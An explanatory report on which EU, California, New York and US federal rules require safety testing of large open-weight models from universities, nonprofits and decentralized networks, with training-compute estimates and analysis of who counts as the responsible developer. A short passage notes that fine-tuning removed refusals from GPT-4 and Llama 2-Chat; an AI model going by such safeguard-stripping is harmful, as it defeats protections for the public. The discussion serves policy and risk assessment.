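# Testing obligations for academic, nonprofit and decentralized model releases

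## How universities, volunteers and networks come to train large models

Apertus is a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict and produce text. Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released it in September 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). Anyone can download, run and alter it, and build products on it. The paper *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) credits about a hundred people at ten institutions, including a law firm.

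The European Union, California and New York now attach safety duties to AI models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Lawmakers were thinking of large companies with products, budgets and legal departments when they wrote these rules. Apertus used about two thirds of the amount at which the strictest EU duties begin. If a successor used 50% more computation than Apertus, someone would have to test it for dangerous abilities, but it isn't obvious whether the universities, the computing centre or the project as a whole would be responsible, or where the money would come from. The problem is worse for volunteer collectives, which may have no bank account, and worse still for networks of strangers who pool their computers over the internet.

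### Weights, release and testing

Nearly all of a language model's learned information is in its weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts gradually until the model predicts text well. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model, so the weights are the part of a release that matters for safety. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and let customers query the models. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves the term "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code, so that others can study or repeat the whole process. Most university and volunteer projects meet that stricter standard, or try to.

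Publishers cannot take back model weights once they have released them. A company that hosts a model can patch a fault, ban an abusive customer or switch the model off. The publisher of an open-weight model can delete the download link, but copies already downloaded keep working, and the publisher cannot see how people use them. A licence helps only a little. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) describes the 13 restrictions on use that BigScience, a volunteer project, wrote into the licence for its 2022 model of the same name. Such a licence gives the publisher grounds to sue a user who breaks it, if the publisher can find the user, and Lambert points out that much of what custom model licences contain has never been tested in court.

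Safeguards don't survive release very well either. Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests by adjusting the same weights that the user now holds. Fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on new examples, can undo this. Hernández-Cano and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuning on a small dataset bypassed the guardrails of GPT-4 and Llama 2-Chat and made the models reproduce their training data.

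This makes pre-release testing especially important. It means evaluating a model for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards before anyone outside the project can obtain it. Evaluators check, for example, whether the model gives real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon or break into a company's network, and how hard it is to get around its refusals. With an open-weight model, they also have to assume that some users will remove the refusals, and measure what the model can do without them.

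### How to estimate the size of a training run

Most rules sort models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that went into training. A rule of thumb gives a good estimate from two figures that open projects usually publish:

FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments that the model reads in training. The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token. As a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as many, adding 4.

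Apertus has 70 billion parameters and read 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24

The Apertus team ran a more detailed count that includes operations the shortcut ignores, and got 6.74 × 10^24, about 7% more.

BLOOM has 176 billion parameters and was trained on 366 billion tokens. The team had collected about 341 billion and repeated some 25 billion of them, because research published during the run suggested that large models of the time were trained on too little text for their size. The formula gives 3.9 × 10^23 operations. Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware. Le Scao and colleagues report about 1.08 million hours of computing on chips that could perform at most 156 trillion operations a second, which gives 6.1 × 10^23. That figure is an upper limit, since the chips can't have run at top speed for every hour. The difference doesn't matter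 for BLOOM, but for a model near a legal threshold, a gap of that size between two reasonable methods could decide whether the model is above or below it.

Many recent models are mixture-of-experts models, which consist of many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. For these models, N should count only the active parameters, meaning those a token passes through. The newest model from Marin, an open research project in the United States, has 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, and was trained on 18 trillion tokens. Its training compute therefore comes to 2.5 × 10^24 floating-point operations. Putting all 535 billion parameters into the formula would give 5.8 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model far above the EU threshold.

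Marin also offers a check on the method. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) puts the compute of Snowball, one of Marin's smaller mixture-of-experts models, at a tenth of that of Marin 32B, an older conventional model. The formula gives about the same ratio, with 1.2 × 10^23 for Snowball (2 billion active parameters, 10 trillion tokens) and 1.2 × 10^24 for Marin 32B (32 billion parameters, 6.4 trillion tokens).

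The estimate covers only the one successful run. Projects also use compute for trial runs, failed runs and evaluation. The BLOOM team estimated that the final training produced only about 37% of the carbon emissions from all of BigScience's computing. How much of the other computing counts toward a threshold is a legal question, and the answer can matter for a project just below the threshold.

### Who supplies the people, the computers and the money

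A company that trains a model hires the staff, buys or rents the chips and owns the result. When universities, volunteers or networks train one, the people, the chips and the owner tend to come from different places.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, started BigScience with language researchers in France after GENCI, the French agency for scientific computing, granted them time on Jean Zay, a supercomputer owned by the French state. The project called itself an open research collaboration. More than 1,200 people from 38 countries registered, and hundreds contributed to its releases. The participants, mostly volunteers, split into 30 working groups, wrote an ethical charter and trained the language model BLOOM on 384 chips over about three and a half months.

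**EleutherAI** began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on Discord and later became a nonprofit institute. Le Scao and colleagues describe it as the only non-corporate group outside China that was building large language models before BigScience. Its models include GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion, and Pythia, a family of models in many sizes that researchers use to study how behaviour changes with scale. EleutherAI relied on borrowed hardware, and the cloud company CoreWeave supplied the chips for GPT-NeoX. A model with 20 billion parameters would have to train on more than 800 billion tokens to reach 10^23 FLOP, and GPT-NeoX trained on fewer.

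The Apertus staff are mostly university researchers and engineers, and the computers are public. CSCS granted the project time on Alps, one of the ten most powerful supercomputers in the world when the team wrote its report. The main run used about 6 million GPU-hours on as many as 4,096 GPUs at once (GPUs are the chips that do most AI training). The team presents Apertus as the first state-of-the-art language model from a fully open, publicly funded academic consortium.

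**Ai2.** The Allen Institute for AI is a research nonprofit that the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014 (GeekWire). It employs its researchers, so it resembles a company more than BigScience does, but it sells nothing of consequence and publishes its data and code. The largest model on the page for Ai2's *OLMo 2* has 32 billion parameters and was trained on up to 6 trillion tokens, which took about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Olmo 3, the successor to OLMo 2, used a dataset of the same size. Ai2 (2025) announced that the US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker NVIDIA had jointly awarded $152 million to a project it leads to build open AI models for science. Ai2's (2026) list of announcements up to November includes no new Olmo base model, but it does include new software for training large mixture-of-experts models, which suggests that the institute is heading toward such models.

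Marin started in 2024 and makes every experiment public while it runs. One full-time research engineer, advised by a few PhD students, kept the 32B run going on Google's chips through the summer of 2025 (Google Open Source Blog, *Training Marin 32B*, 2025). Hall (2026) recalls in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that the project then joined Open Athena, a nonprofit, and grew from one full-time employee to ten within about a year. Only a handful of firms could have attempted its 535-billion-parameter run a few years earlier. The foundation of Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, and his wife Lori donated the computers for that run (Open Athena, *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched*, 2026). Pretraining, the long main phase of training, ended on 5 November 2026 (Dial, *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, 2026).

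Covenant-72B came from decentralized training, in which members of a community contribute computers over the internet. Its developers, most of them at an organisation called Covenant AI, let participants join and leave without approval, while a blockchain protocol scored each contribution and handed out rewards (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). Two earlier internet runs, INTELLECT-1 and Consilience, had admitted only approved participants. Covenant-72B's open participation was still limited by hardware, though, since the organisers expected each participant to bring at least eight of NVIDIA's B200 data-centre chips. Covenant AI published the finished weights and intermediate versions under a permissive licence.

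The table puts these projects side by side. The compute figures are estimates from the formula, apart from the Apertus team's own count.

| Model | Date | Organiser | Legal form | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of EU threshold (10^25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX | 2022 | EleutherAI | Volunteer collective, later a nonprofit | under 10^23 | under 1% |
| BLOOM | July 2022 | BigScience | Open research collaboration | 3.9 × 10^23 | 4% |
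| OLMo 2 32B | 2025 | Ai2 | Nonprofit institute | 1.2 × 10^24 | 12% |
| Marin 32B | 2025 | Marin | Open lab, now part of a nonprofit | 1.2 × 10^24 | 12% |
| Apertus 70B | September 2025 | EPFL, ETH Zurich, CSCS | Publicly funded academic consortium | 6.7 × 10^24 | 67% |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | Covenant AI | Open network of participants under one organiser's protocol | 4.8 × 10^23 | 5% |
| Marin Snowball | October 2026 | Open Athena | Nonprofit | 1.2 × 10^23 | 1% |
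| Marin 535B | Pretraining ended November 2026 | Open Athena | Nonprofit | 2.5 × 10^24 | 25% |

Open Athena billed the 535B model as the largest "open and live" training run in history. It has many more parameters than Apertus but a little over a third of the training compute.

### The distance to company models and to the thresholds

Small companies work at about the same scale as the nonprofits. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a startup's model with 13 billion active parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens using 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Better-funded firms train larger models. In July, Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) introduced an open-weight model with 41 billion active parameters, pretrained on 45 trillion tokens. That comes to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the EU threshold of 10^25. Alibaba has released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, which has 95 billion active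 parameters according to NVIDIA. A model of that size would cross the threshold after about 17.5 trillion tokens, slightly fewer than Marin used to train its latest model.

The largest closed models use far more compute. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, compared the biggest decentralized runs of the time, at 6 × 10^22 to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, with xAI's Grok 4 and found a gap of about a thousandfold. That implies something like 6 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, well above the 10^26 threshold in California and New York. Leading companies seldom publish such numbers, so figures for 2026 have to be extrapolated. Epoch AI estimated that the compute used in the largest runs grows about fivefold a year, which would mean roughly 3 × 10^27 FLOP by now. On these figures, Apertus used about 1% of Grok 4's compute and perhaps 0.25% of that used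 by the largest runs of 2026.

The gap in ability looks narrower. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open models, nearly all of them from companies, about four months behind the best closed ones. Feuer places Snowball nine to fifteen months behind the leading open-weight models of similar size. He also reports that Snowball, before any further training, beats Marin 32B on the benchmarks Marin used to launch that older model, despite using a tenth of the compute. Those benchmarks measure general skill and give little direct evidence about weapons or hacking ability. Still, a project whose methods improve this fast can produce a much stronger model without getting any closer to a threshold defined in FLOP.

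No noncommercial model with published figures has crossed 10^25 FLOP, and Apertus came closest. The duties that begin at 10^25, and the American ones that begin at 10^26, are therefore still hypothetical for universities, volunteers and networks. However, the table leaves out projects that don't disclose how much text their models were trained on, and a state-funded institute may have gone further without disclosing it.

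Academic models may not stay below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP for long. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that, with everything set up, a training run like the one for Apertus takes about 90 days on 4,096 chips. At the same speed, reaching 10^25 FLOP would take about 134 days. Alps has more than 10,000 chips, so a Swiss team could cross the threshold there with a longer slot, and the Apertus team lists training larger models among its next steps. The American threshold of 10^26 FLOP is much further off. Reaching it would occupy every chip in Alps for about 17 months, even if the work spread perfectly across all of them.

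Decentralized projects are further from the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which is about 20 times the compute used to train Covenant-72B. Epoch AI found that the largest decentralized runs had been growing about twentyfold a year since 2020. It also estimated that a network matching the peak capacity of Folding@home, the volunteer project that simulates proteins on people's spare computers, could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in a hundred days. Epoch AI doubts that such networks will catch up with the leading companies this decade, but they could cross the EU threshold without catching up.

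## What current rules require before a large model is released

Among the EU, California, New York and US federal rules, only Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. That duty starts at 10^25 FLOP of training compute. The California and New York laws start at 10^26 FLOP and mostly require developers to publish documents and report accidents. The US federal government relies on voluntary cooperation and has left open-weight models out of its review scheme. No noncommercial project is known to have reached even the EU threshold, so none has a legal duty to test under these rules, though several may have to meet EU documentation requirements.

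### EU duties below 10^25 FLOP

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to the "provider", roughly whoever develops a model and places it on the EU market under their own name. The provider can be hard to identify when many institutions train a model together. The European Commission explains which models count as general-purpose in *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A model probably does if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and is the only body that can enforce this part of the Act.

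BLOOM, Apertus, Covenant-72B and the recent Ai2 and Marin models all exceed the Commission's threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which was 10^22 in the draft. In a footnote to the final version, the Commission explains that the example models below 10^23 came from academic groups and research nonprofits that trained them purely for research, and that it thought them unrepresentative of what the Act should cover.

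Under Article 53, a provider of any general-purpose model must

- write technical documentation and give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, on request;
- give companies that build on the model the information they need to do so;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires model providers to disclose information about their models and to have a copyright policy. The documentation must cover the testing process and evaluation results, but the article prescribes no particular test, so a provider that has run only general benchmarks can report those. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the two documentation duties under certain conditions, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a training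 summary.

These duties under the EU AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2025, a month before the Apertus release. They can apply to EPFL and ETH Zurich even though both are Swiss, because the Act covers providers anywhere who place a model on the EU market. Providers of older models, who could include whoever is responsible for BLOOM, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### EU duties above 10^25 FLOP

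The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk specific to the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk, based on criteria such as benchmark results and number of users. An academic model that performs far better than expected for its training compute could therefore face the heavier duties.

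Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 FLOP or of learning that the model will reach it. Developers reserve computers and choose the size of a model long before training ends, so they usually know early. By the rule of thumb for training compute, a model the size of Apertus reaches 10^25 FLOP after about 24 trillion tokens, against the 15 trillion that Apertus read:

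10^25 ÷ (6 × 70 × 10^9) ≈ 2.4 × 10^13

A consortium that had settled on 24 trillion training tokens and reserved the computers would probably have to notify the Commission months before it had a model to test. For a decentralized run, it is harder to tell when notification is due, because the total amount of training depends on how many people contribute computers. The provider may argue in its notice that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but the Commission may reject the argument.

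Article 55 then requires the provider to evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. The open-source exemption from the documentation duties no longer applies at this point. A provider outside the EU, such as a Swiss university, would have to appoint an authorised representative inside it.

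The safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up for the Commission in 2025, sets out how a provider should do all this. Signing is voluntary. The guidelines describe codes of practice as measures that providers "may implement" to meet Articles 53 and 55, and a provider that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it complies. Signatories write a safety framework and examine four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people. They then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and send the AI Office a report on the model by the time they release it. They normally also bring in independent outside evaluators.

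The chapter requires safeguards to hold up against attacks such as hostile fine-tuning, and the developer must take its method of distribution into account. This standard is hard for an open-weight model to meet because users can train away its refusals. The security commitment is much easier to meet because it stops applying once the developer publishes the weights, and it exempts a model that is less capable than one already available for download. Most academic models would qualify for that exemption because companies publish stronger ones.

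Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market, though withdrawal can't remove copies already downloaded. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A volunteer collective has no turnover, so its maximum fine would be €15 million, although the Commission must keep fines proportionate.

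Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", amended the AI Act on 8 July 2026, less than a month before enforcement began. In the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the definitions of "provider" and "placing on the market" and the exclusions for research are unchanged. The changes to the opening articles mostly concern high-risk AI systems, such as AI in regulated products, and relief for smaller companies. The Commission's proposal did not change the content of Articles 53 and 55. However, the guidelines and the Code predate the amendment, so a project planning a run near 10^25 FLOP should check them against the amended articles.

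### California and New York: every frontier developer

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. The Act, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 FLOP. The count includes any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that the developer applies to the model. A project becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run that it intends to exceed that threshold, but most of its duties arise only when it deploys the model.

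To "deploy" a model is to make it available to a third party for use, modification or copying, so posting its weights for download is deployment. Sharing a model mainly so that a third party can develop or evaluate it is not. A collective could therefore pass unfinished weights among its members, or send them to an outside tester, without triggering the release duties. But if Marin, which shares its work in progress, published an intermediate version that had already passed 10^26 FLOP, that would probably be a deployment.

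The law has two tiers. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Developers below that figure owe much less:

- **A transparency report**, on the developer's website, before or at the moment of release. It gives the developer's website and a way to make contact, the release date, the languages the model supports, the form its output takes (text or images, for example), its intended uses and any restrictions on use.
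- **Incident reports** to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.
- **No materially false or misleading statements** about catastrophic risk from its models.
- **Protection for whistleblowers** among employees who work on safety risks. Volunteers aren't employees, so this would do little for a collective like BigScience.

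A small nonprofit could train a model with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, publish a page with the required facts and release the weights without running any safety tests, and it would comply with California law. The rule against false statements also gives the nonprofit a reason to say nothing about risk, since any claim it makes could be false. The model would be far above the EU threshold, so the nonprofit would have to test it if it also placed the model on the EU market.

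Incident reporting rules are also an odd fit for open-weight models. One kind of critical safety incident is unauthorised access to or modification of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, but an open licence authorises nearly everyone to access and modify them. For an open model, the reportable incidents are therefore mainly harms from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, such as expert-level help with a weapon that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The publisher would probably learn of such harm through news reports.

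New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. An amendment signed in March gave it the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's law and much of the same wording (Wiley, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). It covers models developed, deployed or operating in New York, so it could apply to an open-weight model from anywhere once someone runs it there. The main change for a small developer is a shorter deadline for reporting critical safety incidents. The developer must report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that it happened or having good reason to believe so. That office can also write further reporting rules, so the lower tier's duties could grow without a new law.

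### What revenue adds, and which universities have it

A large frontier developer must publish a framework describing how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, assesses its models against them, uses outside assessors and secures unreleased weights. Its transparency report must also summarise the results of its risk assessments. Wiley's summary lists these results without limiting them to large developers, but the California statute requires them only from large developers, and New York borrowed its language. Large developers must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

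Neither state names a test that a large developer must run. The developer describes its own assessments and must then carry them out, because it can face a penalty for breaking its own framework. This duty is weaker than the one in Article 55, which requires evaluation that meets the state of the art, but a large developer still cannot openly skip testing.

Penalties apply only to large developers. California's civil penalty, up to $1 million per violation, covers those that fail to publish a required document, make a prohibited statement, fail to report an incident or fail to follow their own framework. In New York, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and the violations Wiley lists apply only to large developers. A small developer that never published its transparency report would be breaking the law in both states, but neither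 act sets a fine for this. Under the whistleblower rules, however, an employee can take a California developer of any size to court.

Volunteer collectives and most research nonprofits would clearly fall in the lower tier, but big universities might not. ETH Zurich's annual budget is around two billion Swiss francs, and several American universities take in many times $500 million a year from tuition, grants and hospitals. California's definitions make no exception for nonprofit income and don't define "gross revenues". On a plain reading, a wealthy university that trained a model above 10^26 FLOP would face the same framework requirement as OpenAI. So would a spin-off nonprofit controlled by the university, because affiliates' revenue counts.

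### The federal review and the accord

No federal rule requires developers to test a model before release. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, told agencies to design a framework for voluntary cooperation. The order rules out mandatory licensing, according to Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers may give the government early access to "covered frontier models" before deployment. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) gives the access period as 30 days, while Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) gives it as up to 30 days and describes a classified benchmarking process for advanced hacking abilities.

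Officials finished the framework in August and have kept it secret. Axios reported in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* that it covers closed models that companies volunteer and expressly places no restrictions on open models after release. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, described the exemption as covering open-weight models made by US companies. On 4 August officials previewed the framework to executives from companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Stan (2026) noted in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were mostly absent from the preview. Officials told the industry that they might add open-weight models later, Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*.

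The exclusion appears to stand, as no public report up to early December describes a change. However, in mid-October *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the framework's coverage among the questions that outsiders could not settle. A university lab cannot look up whether its model would qualify.

One argument for leaving open models out is that the scheme depends on companies that want the government's goodwill, and the strongest open models come from Chinese firms such as Moonshot and Alibaba, which have little reason to want it. Reviewing only American open models would slow them down without affecting their main competitors. But a month of government testing is most useful when the developer can't withdraw the model after release. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, told Axios that the policy could give Chinese open-source companies a boost.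 Excluding noncommercial projects also deprives them of testing that government evaluators could have done and that the projects can't afford themselves.

The newest federal measure is an accord that President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. None of the six signatories is a university or a nonprofit research institute, and the meeting that set the accord's deadlines on 3 December involved the same companies.

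The companies that signed the pledges agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have independent board committees review compliance by the January date, according to the White House statement carried in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post). Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The pledges cover only the signatories, so Nvidia's signature creates no duty for the many outside projects that train on its chips. A collective that wanted to join would also struggle to meet the commitments as written, because they assume that a signatory has a board.

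| Rule | Duty | Kind | Threshold | Addressee | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 53 | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content | Mainly disclosure | About 10^23 FLOP | Every provider of a general-purpose model; fewer duties for open-source releases | In force, with fines |
| EU, Article 52 | Notify the Commission within two weeks | Disclosure | 10^25 FLOP, reached or foreseen | Provider | In force, with fines |
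| EU, Article 55 | Evaluate, mitigate risks, report incidents, secure the model | **Testing** | 10^25 FLOP, or designation | Provider of a systemic-risk model | In force, with fines |
| California SB 53, lower tier | Basic transparency report, incident reports, no false statements, whistleblower protection | Mainly disclosure | 10^26 FLOP | Every frontier developer | In force; no civil penalty below $500 million revenue |
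| California SB 53, upper tier | Published safety framework, risk assessment results | Testing as the developer's own framework describes | 10^26 FLOP and over $500 million revenue | Large frontier developer | In force, up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, lower tier | Basic transparency report, incident reports within 72 hours | Disclosure | 10^26 FLOP | Every frontier developer | From 1 January 2027; listed penalties fall on large developers |
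| New York RAISE Act, upper tier | As in California, plus a statement of ownership | Testing as the developer's own framework describes | 10^26 FLOP and over $500 million revenue | Large frontier developer | From 1 January 2027, up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Government access for up to 30 days before release | Government testing | Not public | Developers of closed models who volunteer | Voluntary; open-weight models excluded |
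| US accord of September 2026 | Safety team, external auditor, internal controls, board review | Audit | None | Six signatory companies | Voluntary |

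## Who counts as the developer of a jointly trained model

In the EU, the safety duties fall on a model's provider, and in California and New York they fall on its frontier developer. A company that trains a model with its own staff and releases it under its own brand is both. In a joint project, one party may supply the computers, another the engineers and a third the name on the release. The EU definition depends on who develops the model and releases it under their name, while the state definitions depend on who trained it or started the training. The same project can therefore have one responsible party under EU law and another under New York law.

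### The EU test

Article 3(3) of the AI Act allows individuals, companies and public bodies such as ministries and state universities to be providers, as well as any "other body". "Other body" seems to leave room for a group with no legal personality, meaning one that can't sign contracts or own property in its own name.

The provider must also have developed the model, or had someone else develop it, and placed it on the market under its own name or trademark. Charging money does not affect who the provider is, though a free release raises a separate question of whether the model is on the market at all.

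"Had someone else develop it" covers commissioned work. In an example from the European Commission, an actor that has another actor develop a model on its behalf and then releases the model is the provider. If a foundation paid a university lab to train a model and published it as the foundation's own, the foundation would have the provider's duties even though the lab did all the technical work. If the foundation gave the lab a grant and the lab published the model under its own name, the lab would be the provider.

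A repository like Hugging Face doesn't become the provider of a model when someone uploads it, because the repository didn't develop or commission the model and doesn't present it as its own. If hosting were enough, Hugging Face would have to document every large model its users upload. A repository can still be the provider of models it trains itself.

Under the Commission's default rule for joint projects, the provider is usually the coordinator when a collaborative or consortium has a model developed for it and releases the model. The consortium itself might instead be the provider, and the Commission decides case by case. The rule does not define "coordinator", which could mean the body that brought the partners together, the one that runs the training or the one that handles the paperwork.

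Under its guidelines, the Commission may look at who controls the weights to decide whether the original provider or someone downstream has modified a model. The same reasoning suits a consortium, since the party that holds the final weights is the one that can test them and decide whether to publish them.

The EU threshold applies to all the computation used to train a model, so a coordinator would have to add up what every partner contributed. The Commission also treats all work from the start of the main pretraining run onward as part of one model, including later work that others do on the provider's behalf.

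### The state test

California and New York define a frontier developer in almost the same words, as a "person who has trained, or initiated the training of" a model above 10^26 FLOP. The definitions do not depend on whose name is on the release, and neither state has a rule about coordinators of joint training. A repository host is not a frontier developer, because it did not train the model or initiate its training.

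The two states differ on who is a "person". The New York State Senate's *§ 1420. Definitions* (2026) lists individuals, proprietorships, firms, partnerships, joint ventures, syndicates, business trusts, companies, corporations, limited liability companies, associations and committees, and ends with "any other nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert". The last phrase would cover an unregistered volunteer collective.

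The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) uses "person" but does not define it, and neither does the codified chapter in Counsel Stack. A company, a nonprofit or an individual is clearly a person in ordinary legal usage. An unregistered group is less clearly one, although the individuals who launched its training run would still be persons.

This gap matters when partners divide up the computing. Suppose four institutions each spend 4 × 10^25 FLOP on one shared model, for a total of 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the threshold. The definition covers a person who "has used, or intends to use" more compute than the threshold, and read literally, it covers none of the four. In New York, the four are a group acting in concert, and the group has used all of the compute. In California, a lawyer for the consortium would certainly argue that no frontier developer exists, though a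 court might well reject the argument because the California act tells courts to construe it liberally in favour of its purposes.

### Is a state university a "person"?

New York's definition appears to leave out state universities, because they are governmental. Some are legally corporations, and the definition lists "corporation", but the phrase "any other nongovernmental organization" implies that the organisations listed before it are nongovernmental too. The drafters probably chose "nongovernmental" deliberately, since the definition of "person" in California Government Code's *Section 82047* (2025), part of the state's political reform law, has the same list in the same order but ends with "any other organization".

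The New York State Senate's *§ 1426. Exceptions* (2026) also expressly exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state from the act, to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models. It exempts Empire AI, the state's academic computing consortium, entirely. Together, the definition and the exception treat universities differently for reasons unrelated to how dangerous their models are. The University of Texas would probably escape the act as a government body, and Columbia would escape it while doing academic research. Stanford and MIT, which are private and outside New York, would be covered.

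California's answer depends on case law. In *Stone v. Alameda Health System* (Corrigan, 2024), the state's Supreme Court set out the traditional rule that general words in a statute don't cover government agencies unless the statute expressly includes them. It held that a public hospital authority didn't owe its staff the meal and rest breaks that private employers owe, partly because the labour code's definition of "person" lists entities usually associated with the private sector. Lower courts have applied similar reasoning to the Business and Professions Code, which also contains the frontier developer rules. *Community Memorial Hospital v. County of Ventura* (Gilbert, 1996) held that a county was not a "person" under two of that code's competition statutes. A later appeal ruling, available on Justia, describes a trial judge dismissing claims against a state board on the same ground, relying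 mainly on a case against the University of California.

The rule has an exception, which Corrigan takes from a 1976 case about the University of California. General wording excludes government bodies only if covering them would infringe the state's sovereign powers. It's hard to see how publishing a model's release date and supported languages would infringe those powers. Courts also look for signs of what the legislature intended, which are mixed here. The act's opening findings credit "public and private universities" with part of California's lead in AI. Its section on CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster, names the University of California, which suggests that legislators named the university when they meant to include it.

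A state university in California is therefore more likely outside the act than inside it, but it isn't safe to rely on that without a court ruling. The state could settle the matter sooner by changing the definition of "frontier developer". By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition, considering input from academics and the open-source community and how easily a person can tell in advance whether the act covers them.

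In the EU none of this is in doubt, because the definition of provider includes public authorities.

### BigScience

BLOOM is far too small to fall under the EU's testing duty, but whoever counts as its provider may have to publish a summary of its training data and adopt a copyright policy by August 2027.

Accounts conflict on who coordinated BLOOM's development. Le Scao and colleagues write that BigScience did. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), a study of 14 open model projects, describes BigScience as a collaboration coordinated by Hugging Face. An official quoted in CNRS's *Release of largest trained open-science multilingual language model ever* calls BigScience a consortium and a public-private collaboration.

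The project's internal history supports the case for Hugging Face as the developer. According to BigScience's *Short history*, the idea came out of talks in early 2021 between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and two people from GENCI and IDRIS, the French bodies behind the Jean Zay supercomputer. Hugging Face's science team then helped develop the project and the application for 5 million hours of computing. BigScience's *Organisation* lists Wolf as general chair, alongside a steering committee and a committee for organising events.

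The volunteers discussed setting up a legal entity but never did. *BigScience* (2022), the participants' case study of the project, reports that without one, the project could not pay contributors or cover expenses other than compute, such as licensing fees, and some companies' legal departments made it hard for their staff to join. Hugging Face often put in its own resources to meet deadlines.

Hugging Face is thus the likely provider under the EU rule. It helped start the project, one of its employees chaired it, and it stepped in when the volunteers couldn't deliver. The best counterargument is that the Act requires the provider to release the model under its own name, and this model came out under BigScience's name. If the Commission gave that more weight, BigScience would be the provider as an "other body", and the Commission would be regulating a group with no bank account. The answer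 would also change if BigScience had registered an association to own the model and manage the release.

GENCI and IDRIS are unlikely to be BLOOM's providers. They supplied the computer and helped to conceive the project, but they didn't have BLOOM developed for them or release it as their own. If a grant had required the project to deliver the model to the French state, and the state had then published it, the state would more likely be a provider.

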